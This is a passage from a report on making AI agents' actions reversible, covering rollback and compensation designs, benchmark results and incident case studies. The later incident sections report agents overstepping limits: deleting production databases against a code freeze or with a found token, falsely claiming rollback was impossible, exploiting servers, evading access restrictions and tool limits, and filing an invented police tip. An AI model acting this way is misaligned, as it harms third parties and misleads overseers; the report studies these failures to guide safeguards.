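If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every such tool would interrupt ordinary work. A command that prints text, for example, needs no compensation. But if nobody has listed a compensation for the refund tool and the model can't find one, RAC could finish its rollback without recovering the money. A company should therefore label every tool, including those that need no compensation and those that need one but have none.

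*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) makes compensation part of the policy. The architecture has one plane that decides whether an action is allowed and four that enforce the decision, for networks, identities, devices and data. When the policy permits an action with side effects, the decision includes instructions for compensating it. Policy writers classify each action as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and those that are not compensable need explicit permission. The engine can stop a call without compensation only until the call leaves the system. Tallam measured the core of the policy engine, including its speed and audit records, but not rollbacks.

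Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, go further and check for a way back before each action. People first write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, using five tiers:

1. Another tool reverses the action exactly.
2. Another tool reverses it if a stated condition holds.
3. Another tool compensates for it at some loss.
4. The action uses something up irreversibly.
5. The action has an effect outside the system.

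Each tier determines a score between 0 and 1, which is always 0 for the last two tiers. POLAR looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, gives that sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't carry out the undo steps to see whether they work.

The table shows each model's average reward on τ²-bench, first without POLAR and then with it. Each task is scored from 0 to 1. The models are listed from weakest to strongest on the airline tasks.

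| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.13 → 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 → 0.47 | 0.05 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.21 → 0.11 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.48 | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.53 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.09 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.27 |

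The weaker agents improved on airline tasks, while the two strongest got worse at both airline and retail tasks. Weak agents may simply do better on airline tasks when something stops them from changing records, in which case the improvements have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, a version with only the first tier blocked almost every change, because no airline tool has an exact inverse. It still raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version.

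In retail, POLAR mostly blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders because they have effects outside the system. Customers often have good reasons to ask for them. A refund would presumably fall into the same tier, so a strict version of this gate would stop the refund agent from doing its job.

### Reversing the 15 refunds

As with any decision flip, a refund on the list of 15 isn't necessarily wrong. The customer may have been owed the money, and taking it back would then be a mistake, so someone has to check each case first.

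Suppose the refunds were $1,200 each, or $18,000 in total, and staff find that nine customers were owed the full amount. The other six received a combined $7,200 that they shouldn't have. Each of these six refunds has three effects that must be handled separately.

| Effect | Restore | Compensate or correct | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Possible from a backup, but the ledger would then omit a real payment | Add an entry for the money the customer owes, and close it when the money returns | Both entries, which auditors need |
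| Payment | Possible only if the company can still cancel it | Ask for repayment, or charge the customer where the law and the contract allow | Fees, delay and possibly an unpaid debt |
| Confirmation e-mail | Impossible once it has arrived | Send a correction | Two messages, and a customer who may have relied on the first |

The treatments depend on one another. If the accounts team reverses only the ledger entry, the books will show the company holding $1,200 that is still in the customer's account. The correction e-mail must also wait until the company knows whether it cancelled the payment or needs the customer to send it back.

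Suppose one payment hasn't settled and the company cancels it. Of the other five customers, three repay and two don't. The company recovers $4,800 of the $7,200 and loses $2,400, plus the staff time. If it had charged all 15 customers automatically, it would have taken $10,800 from nine who were owed it.

### Finding every effect

The replay produces a list of permitted requests, but the company still has to trace what each one led to. A refund might also cancel a customer's loyalty points, change a tax report and cause another agent to close a complaint. The agent may have saved a note that refunds of $1,200 go through. Unless each effect is recorded with the original refund's number, someone has to search for them by hand.

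Few agent systems keep such links. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on agents whose stored information persists between tasks. They found 269 that dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 that offered any way to roll something back. Many of these works concern memory and had no reason to reverse outside actions, so the figure doesn't measure how many commercial agents can do so. But even the 27 mix three different abilities:

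- restoring something the agent has stored, such as a fact in its memory
- compensating for a partly finished task
- undoing an effect outside the agent, such as a payment

Ding and colleagues note that benchmarks for agents usually check whether an action was correct, but not whether the agent recorded what someone would need to trace and repair it later.

Copies cause a similar problem. In many of the surveyed memory systems, deleting a record doesn't delete the summaries and search indexes made from it. The refund company could correct its ledger and still have the wrong refund in last night's export to the accounting system, in a monthly report and in an agent's summary of the customer's history. An agent that reads the old summary may tell the customer that everything is in order.

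### Later work and other agents

Restoring a whole database is fast, but it also erases every record made after the backup. Agents issued 995 refunds during the week the mistyped limit was in force, and the old limit would have allowed 980 of them. Restoring Monday's ledger to remove the other 15 would also erase the records of those 980. The payments would still have gone out, so agents might issue some of those refunds again.

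STRATUS reduces this problem by restoring only the resources an agent touched, but restoring a record still overwrites any edits others have made to it since. STRATUS avoids such conflicts by blocking changes from other agents until the repair ends, which is practical for a repair of 20 commands but not if the block had to last a week. For older changes, adding a compensating entry is safer than restoring the record because it leaves later work in place.

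Agents that work at the same time can also interfere with a reversal. Suppose an automatic job is about to charge a customer $1,200 while an employee is arranging a bank transfer for the same amount with the customer by phone. If both go ahead, the company owes the customer $1,200. Tallam recommends optimistic concurrency control, in which each process works without a lock but checks for conflicting changes before it commits. In this example, the charge should go through only if the customer still owes the money at that moment. This is similar to the check that Zheng and colleagues found most effective for ordinary actions.

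### Duplicate actions after a restart

A reversal can itself go wrong halfway. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an outside system carries out a request but its reply gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the request took effect, and if it tries again, it may, for example, charge a customer twice.

The main experiment used 12 workflows and two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The agents completed 83.54% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When a reply got lost, they recovered in only 46.72% of the tasks they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying caused duplicate effects in 53.33% of runs. Sah and colleagues found the same gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial models.

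A standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same when an agent repeats a request, so that the receiving system can recognise the repeat and ignore it. Where the system supported these keys, recovery rose from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers, with no duplicates. But only three of the 12 workflows involved such a system. Across all 12, adding keys reduced the share of runs with duplicates only to 45.42%, because the other systems ignored the keys.

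A log on the agent's side hardly helped, and duplicates occurred in 51.67% of runs. The log showed that the agent had sent a request, but not whether the other system had acted on it, and the experiment didn't let the agent check. Keys were also ineffective in the tested workflows where a failure interrupted a multi-part change.

When the refund company charges customers back, it should give each reversal a key based on the original refund's number and confirm that the payment service won't process the same key twice. Without that protection, the job should check the customer's recent payments before retrying. Sah and colleagues list failures during compensation as a separate type of fault but don't test it in their experiments, so there is little evidence on how often reversals go wrong.

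### What a checkpoint leaves out

A checkpoint contains only the state its designers chose to save. If a coding agent's checkpoint stores only a project's files, restoring it brings back the old files but doesn't undo a change the agent made to a remote database or withdraw a package it published.

*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) presents TaskVM, a system for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. TaskVM doesn't own the data in those applications and can't roll it all back at once, so it marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it shows which steps it would restore and flags the effects it can't compensate for automatically.

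In a study with 37 participants, TaskVM gave people a stronger sense of control over recovery, and more trust, than a chat interface did. The added trust is useful only if the labels are right. Both interfaces showed replayed runs with the same outcomes, so the study did not measure whether TaskVM helped people recover more.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state without reversing its effects can create new errors. If the company rewinds a refund agent to a point before it paid a refund, the agent may pay it again. RAC's summary of completed compensations helps prevent such errors, and a similar note should list the effects that remain, for example, "this customer has received $1,200 and has not repaid it".

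Checkpoints also take time and storage. Tallam points out that saving an agent's state before an action takes more of both as the agent's context grows, and suggests saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint. The refund company could save a full checkpoint before each payment and skip it for lookups, which leave nothing to undo.

### Permission to reverse

Withdrawing a policy can also remove the permissions needed to repair its effects. If the company reacts to the mistyped limit by cutting off the agent's access to the payment service, the agent can no longer cancel the payment that hasn't settled. If the company charges back a $1,200 refund and then learns that the customer was owed it, the restored $500 limit will prevent the agent from paying it again.

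The planned e-mail rule would also stop an agent from sending the correction if the agent had opened the customer's identity documents while investigating the refund.

In Tallam's architecture, a rule that permits an action under some condition also permits its compensation if the condition stops being true. But every permission has an expiry date, after which the engine ignores it, so a company that adopts both principles has to let the permission to compensate outlast the permission to act. The refund company could simply create a separate recovery role for a few trained staff. The role would cover only the 15 listed refunds, allow each reversal once, and expire after a month.

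### Delaying the actions that are hard to reverse

Since compensation recovers only part of the loss, it often makes sense to keep an action reversible for longer. The simplest method is a holding period. If wrong refunds go out at a steady rate, the share that the company can still cancel when it discovers the error is

min(1, holding period ÷ time until discovery).

With 15 wrong refunds in the week before discovery, the company could still cancel about 2 under a one-day hold, about 6 under a three-day hold, and all 15 under a seven-day hold. A hold therefore does little good unless someone checks for errors while it lasts.

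The main drawback of a hold is that customers who are owed money have to wait. The company can avoid most of this by holding only refunds above $500. The old limit doesn't allow refunds that large, so the hold delays nobody until someone raises the limit, by mistake or on purpose. The hold should apply to the total refunded per order, so that agents can't avoid it by splitting refunds.

Other methods also limit the damage, at different costs.

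| Method | Effect on the 15 refunds of $1,200 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold refunds above $500 for three days | The company can still cancel about 6 | Customers with valid claims above $500 wait three days |
| Cap the weekly total of refunds above $500 at $3,000 | Only 2 go out, worth $2,400 | Valid refunds stop once the week's total reaches the cap |
| Require a person's approval above $500 | All 15 wait for a decision | 2.5 hours of review at ten minutes each |
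| Have the agent draft every refund for a person to send | All 15 wait for a decision | About 163 hours of review a week under the old limit |

Approval and drafts prevent wrong payments only if reviewers notice them. A person who has to send 980 drafts a week will probably check each one less carefully than one who sees 15 unusual cases. Drafts work better for messages than for payments, since someone can often check an e-mail in a few seconds.

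These safeguards are also policies, and someone can mistype them. The company should enforce them in the payment system and have a different team maintain them, so that one edit can't remove both the limit and the protection behind it.

A company can also delay deletions. Moving a file to a backup before erasing it, as STRATUS does, takes some storage but makes most mistakes easy to undo. However, the data still exists, which is a problem if a customer has asked the company to erase it. The backup needs its own deletion date, and the company should tell the customer when the data will be permanently erased.

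Some actions, such as blocking a stolen card, lose their value if they are delayed. Others can go out of date while they wait, as previews do, so the system should check them again before releasing them.

The order of the steps matters too. The refund agent can record the refund as pending, send the payment when the hold ends, and only then send the confirmation. If the company discovers the error during the hold, it cancels the pending entry and has no false confirmation to correct. But a customer who hears nothing for three days may write again and start a second refund, so the agent should immediately acknowledge the request and say when to expect a decision.

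## What incidents show about failed releases and failed reversals

In 2025, Google Cloud and Cloudflare released changes that caused failures across much of the internet, and both published detailed accounts. The systems that failed were ordinary software, not AI agents, but they resemble a policy engine because a central service applied shared rules or settings to every request, and a single change could reach the whole service at once. The cases of failed or partial reversal involve agents that deleted two companies' databases and took unwanted actions on other people's websites.

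### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud checks requests against policies such as quotas, which limit how much of a service each customer may use. Google added new code to Service Control, the component that does the checking, and released it one region at a time without trouble. But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the rollout, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025).

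On June 12, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, an automated update inserted a policy with some fields blank. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Google's new code tried to read the blank fields and crashed, then crashed again each time it restarted. Google says in its report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced in full, that the code had no feature flag. A flag would have let engineers turn the code on for internal projects first, and Google says staging would then have caught the fault.

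Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten, according to a timeline by BTW Media. Recovery took much longer. Google (2025) says in its first short report that it bypassed the faulty quota check, which restored most regions within two hours. In the us-central1 region, the policy database became overloaded and recovery took three hours. Several products had backlogs for up to another hour, and AppSheet, a tool for building apps, came back about five hours after the outage began.

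Google ended the outage by skipping the quota check, which was tolerable because the likely result was some excess use. If the refund company skipped its limit check to get its agents working again, the agents could pay refunds of any size. Its emergency switch, which sends every request to a person, therefore has to work even when the engine is down.

The case also shows that canary releases of new engine code test only the parts that current policies use. Suppose the refund company's engine gains support for a list of exempt customers. The canary won't run that code until some policy contains such a list, so the company should add a few invented policies to the test, including one with an empty list.

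### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out unwanted bots. Its bot filter relies on a file that lists the features a machine-learning model uses. Every server receives a new copy of this file every few minutes. As Cloudflare (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, engineers changed the permissions on a database at 11:05 UTC that day. The query that builds the file then began to return duplicate rows, and the file grew from about 60 features to more than 200. The servers' software had a fixed limit of 200 features, so it crashed.

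Cloudflare's engineers were applying a permission change to a database gradually, but the file built from that database went to the whole network. Every five minutes, the servers received either a good file or a bad one, depending on whether the query that built it had run on an updated part of the database. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which made the team suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, went down by coincidence.

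An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. By 13:37 the team was confident that the file was the trigger and focused on restoring an earlier version. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent a known good one to every server at 14:30. Most traffic then recovered, but a backlog of login attempts slowed the customer dashboard for another 50 minutes, and the last services returned to normal at 17:06. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors networks from outside, also saw failures begin at about 11:30.

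Servers on an older version of the software stayed up but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots turned away ordinary visitors. An agent's policy engine could fail in the same way if a fraud score went wrong. It would still return decisions that look normal, and nobody would get an error message.

The outage also locked most customers out of the dashboard where they manage their settings, because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Cloudflare's own staff faced a similar risk, since they reach internal systems through the company's security products. Cloudflare later reported that it had built backup routes to 18 key services and held a drill with more than 200 staff in April 2026.

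### Cloudflare, December 2025

The December outage began with an urgent fix to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Cloudflare gradually released a change that let its firewall inspect more of each request. But an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger requests, so engineers switched it off using a system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on December 5, 2025*).

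The testing tool worked much like shadow mode, evaluating new rules before customers could use them. The kill switch correctly skipped the test rules, but the older servers then looked for the results of those rules, found none and returned errors. The bug had been in the code for years. Staff followed the written procedure and had used the kill switch in earlier incidents, but never on that type of rule. The refund company should test its emergency switches on every type of rule it uses.

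The three outages unfolded as follows.

| | Google Cloud, June 12 | Cloudflare, November 18 | Cloudflare, December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Policy data with blank fields | Database permissions, which enlarged a file | Kill switch on test rules |
| Spread | Worldwide within seconds | A new file to all servers every five minutes | Whole network in about a minute |
| Detection | Engineers at work within two minutes | Automated test three minutes after first errors | Alerts after three minutes |
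| What ended it | Bypassing the quota check | Restoring an earlier file | Reverting the change |
| Main recovery | Two hours, or three in one region | Three hours | 25 minutes |
| What remained | Backlogs | Overloaded logins and services to restart | No further disruption reported |

The shortest outage was the one engineers could end by reverting the change they had just made. It still affected customers who account for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves.

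In all three cases, engineers released one part gradually, and a different part went everywhere at once. Google staged the code but not the policy data. Cloudflare staged the database change in November but not the resulting file, and in December it staged the firewall change but not the kill switch. The refund company could make the same mistake if it canaries a higher limit for business accounts while a nightly job replaces the list of business accounts across the whole fleet at once. Anything that can change a decision needs a staged release, including the data that a rule reads.

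Cloudflare has since built a system that releases configuration in stages, monitors the results and reverts a bad change automatically. If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps the old one where possible. The company says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible, since both faults produced errors immediately. But monitoring a staged release for errors wouldn't catch a mistyped refund limit, because it doesn't produce any.

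### A change to Grok's instructions

Grok is a chatbot from the AI company xAI that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Four days later, xAI said on X that the cause was an update to code upstream of the model, and that the update had added unwanted lines to Grok's instructions. The update was active for about 16 hours before xAI switched off the public replies.

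To find the cause, xAI tested the instructions with different lines removed. It identified three lines as responsible, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its values and to echo extremist posts. A reviewer might have objected to the first line, but the other two look like ordinary style advice. Prose policies are hard to review because the effect of a line depends on the other lines and on what users write.

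xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The instructions it publishes on GitHub also contained a recently added line encouraging politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed that line on July 8. It isn't among the three lines the company blamed.

Two months earlier, after an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, xAI had promised that employees would no longer be able to edit them without review. xAI said the July lines came in through a code update, which a review of prompt edits might miss. A company can guard against this by comparing the full text the model receives before and after every release, whichever file was edited.

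The reversal was only partial. xAI removed the old code and deleted many of the posts, but people had already seen them and shared screenshots.

### Two deleted databases

Also in July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform writes and runs software for users. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The freeze was a written instruction that nothing outside the agent enforced.

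The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and confirmed that the platform kept backups. He also announced automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. People handling such an incident should test the recovery tools themselves, because an agent may be wrong when it says an action can or cannot be reversed.

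The second deletion was harder to repair. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and keeps its data with Railway, a hosting company. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and the attached backups in nine seconds, with a single call to Railway. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from a third company, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted as lifeof_jer.

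The agent had been doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. According to a summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town, it decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete production volumes without confirmation. Some descriptions of the incident mention a narrow credential and others a powerful one because the token had very broad permissions despite its narrow purpose.

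Accounts of the recovery also differ. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes months of data as wiped out, but 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that both Crane and Railway say the data has been recovered. Many reports say the disruption lasted 30 hours, a figure from the timeline in Crane's post, written the day after the deletion. If the data returned only after that post, the full recovery took longer.

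Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so the same call deleted both. The refund company's ledger backups would be just as vulnerable if the refund agent, or any token it could find, had permission to delete them. They belong in a separate account that no agent can access.

Crane also published what the post calls the agent's written confession, a list of the safety rules it had violated. The list suggests that the agent's instructions included the rules but nothing enforced them. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards produces a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

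### Claude's actions on outside websites

Nobody noticed some harmful actions until months later. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or a fee that restricted access to data
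- using services that shorten web addresses to evade limits in a tool for fetching pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's online form to send an invented tip about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

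Anthropic found most of the cases by searching old transcripts in a review it began in July 2026. It considers their real-world impact minimal, but it can't reverse them in any strict sense. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies, so the agencies can discard a false tip or repair a server, but the model has already read the restricted data.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that the company then made an emergency policy change, switching off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Restricting access quickly was sensible here, because a delayed test harms nobody outside the company. However, some of the evaluations had internet access on purpose, to grade Claude on real-world tasks, and these now have to wait or use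 copies of websites.

According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new software blocked every case in its report. If Anthropic ran the software on the recorded cases, that was a useful replay, but it doesn't show how many legitimate requests the software would block or what the models would try once blocked. The fourth kind of action on Anthropic's list was a way around a restriction.

Searching old records can also miss cases, as Anthropic found with four more serious incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models got into outside companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

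Anthropic found three of these incidents in about 141,000 transcripts of security tests where it believed internet access was possible. That search relied on AI agents and missed a group of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

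The refund company would have the same difficulty listing the refunds that its mistyped limit let through. Its replay of old decisions would find them all only if the log covers every agent that used the faulty version, including any test agents that someone set up and forgot.

### Which measures would probably have caught each failure

The entries in this table are judgements made in hindsight, because no organisation has rerun its incident with a different safeguard in place. "Caught" includes stopping the harm while it was still small. The last row covers the four kinds of action in Anthropic's October report.

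| Case | Formal comparison | Replay | Shadow mode | Canary | Holding period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| Grok, July 2025 | No | Likely | Likely | Likely | Possibly |
| Replit, July 2025 | Likely | Unlikely | No | No | Likely |
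| PocketOS, April 2026 | Likely | Unlikely | No | No | Likely |
| Claude on outside websites, 2026 | Possibly | Unlikely | No | Unlikely | Possibly |

In the three outages, the software failed as soon as it handled an affected request. Running even a small sample of recorded requests through the complete system with the new data or setting would probably have revealed the fault. A solver would probably have missed it, because it compares what two policies permit without testing whether the engine can read them. Shadow mode would have worked only on a separate copy of the software, because if the engine evaluates the trial and live policies in the same program, a crash stops both.

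Before releasing Grok's new instructions, xAI could have had the model answer recorded posts under the complete set and checked the replies. The sample would have needed to include hostile posts, since those were the ones Grok echoed. A canary release would have exposed fewer readers. Delaying publication would have helped only if someone had read the replies in the meantime, and that is hard to do when people expect a chatbot to answer within seconds.

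A canary release would not have helped in the two database cases, because nobody had released a new policy. It would have been more useful to check the agent's actual permissions against a fixed boundary, such as "no agent may delete production data". Amazon's Zelkova does this kind of check for cloud policies. In the PocketOS case, the check would also have had to cover every token the agent could find, not just those it had been given. A holding period on deletions would probably have helped even if the check had failed, because both owners noticed the loss quickly.

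Claude's actions on outside websites varied too much for any single measure to cover. Requiring approval or a delay before the agent submitted any form might have stopped the invented tip, but it wouldn't have prevented the agent from reading restricted data. In the more serious security tests, the simplest safeguard would have been to try to reach an outside website before each test and cancel the test if it could be reached.

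### Selection, missing denominators and interested authors

These cases aren't a representative sample of failed changes. An outage at Cloudflare affects so many people that the company has to explain it, whereas a firm that pays a few wrong refunds a day may never notice, and has little reason to publish if it does. Companies also rarely publish a report when a canary stops a bad release. The cases therefore show how changes can fail, but not how often they do or how many failures staged releases prevent.

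Most of the reports give no denominator either. Rijo points out that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents found, the number of transcripts reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. The September report gives totals, but the resulting rates are very different. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. Neither rate applies to a refund agent, because the larger total includes many runs in which the model couldn't reach the internet, and the smaller one consists of security tests in which the models' task was to attack systems.

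Those who reported these incidents also have their own interests. Google and Cloudflare want customers to believe the problem is fixed, Crane was in dispute with two suppliers, and xAI and Anthropic investigated their own products. Their timelines are usually more reliable than their judgements of severity, because outsiders can check when a service failed but not whether an effect was "minimal".

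Agreement between sources can be misleading when they share an origin. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare’s latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* largely agrees with Cloudflare's conclusion about the December outage, but it relies on the report Cloudflare published the same day. ThousandEyes' measurements of the November outage are stronger support because they come from its own monitoring.
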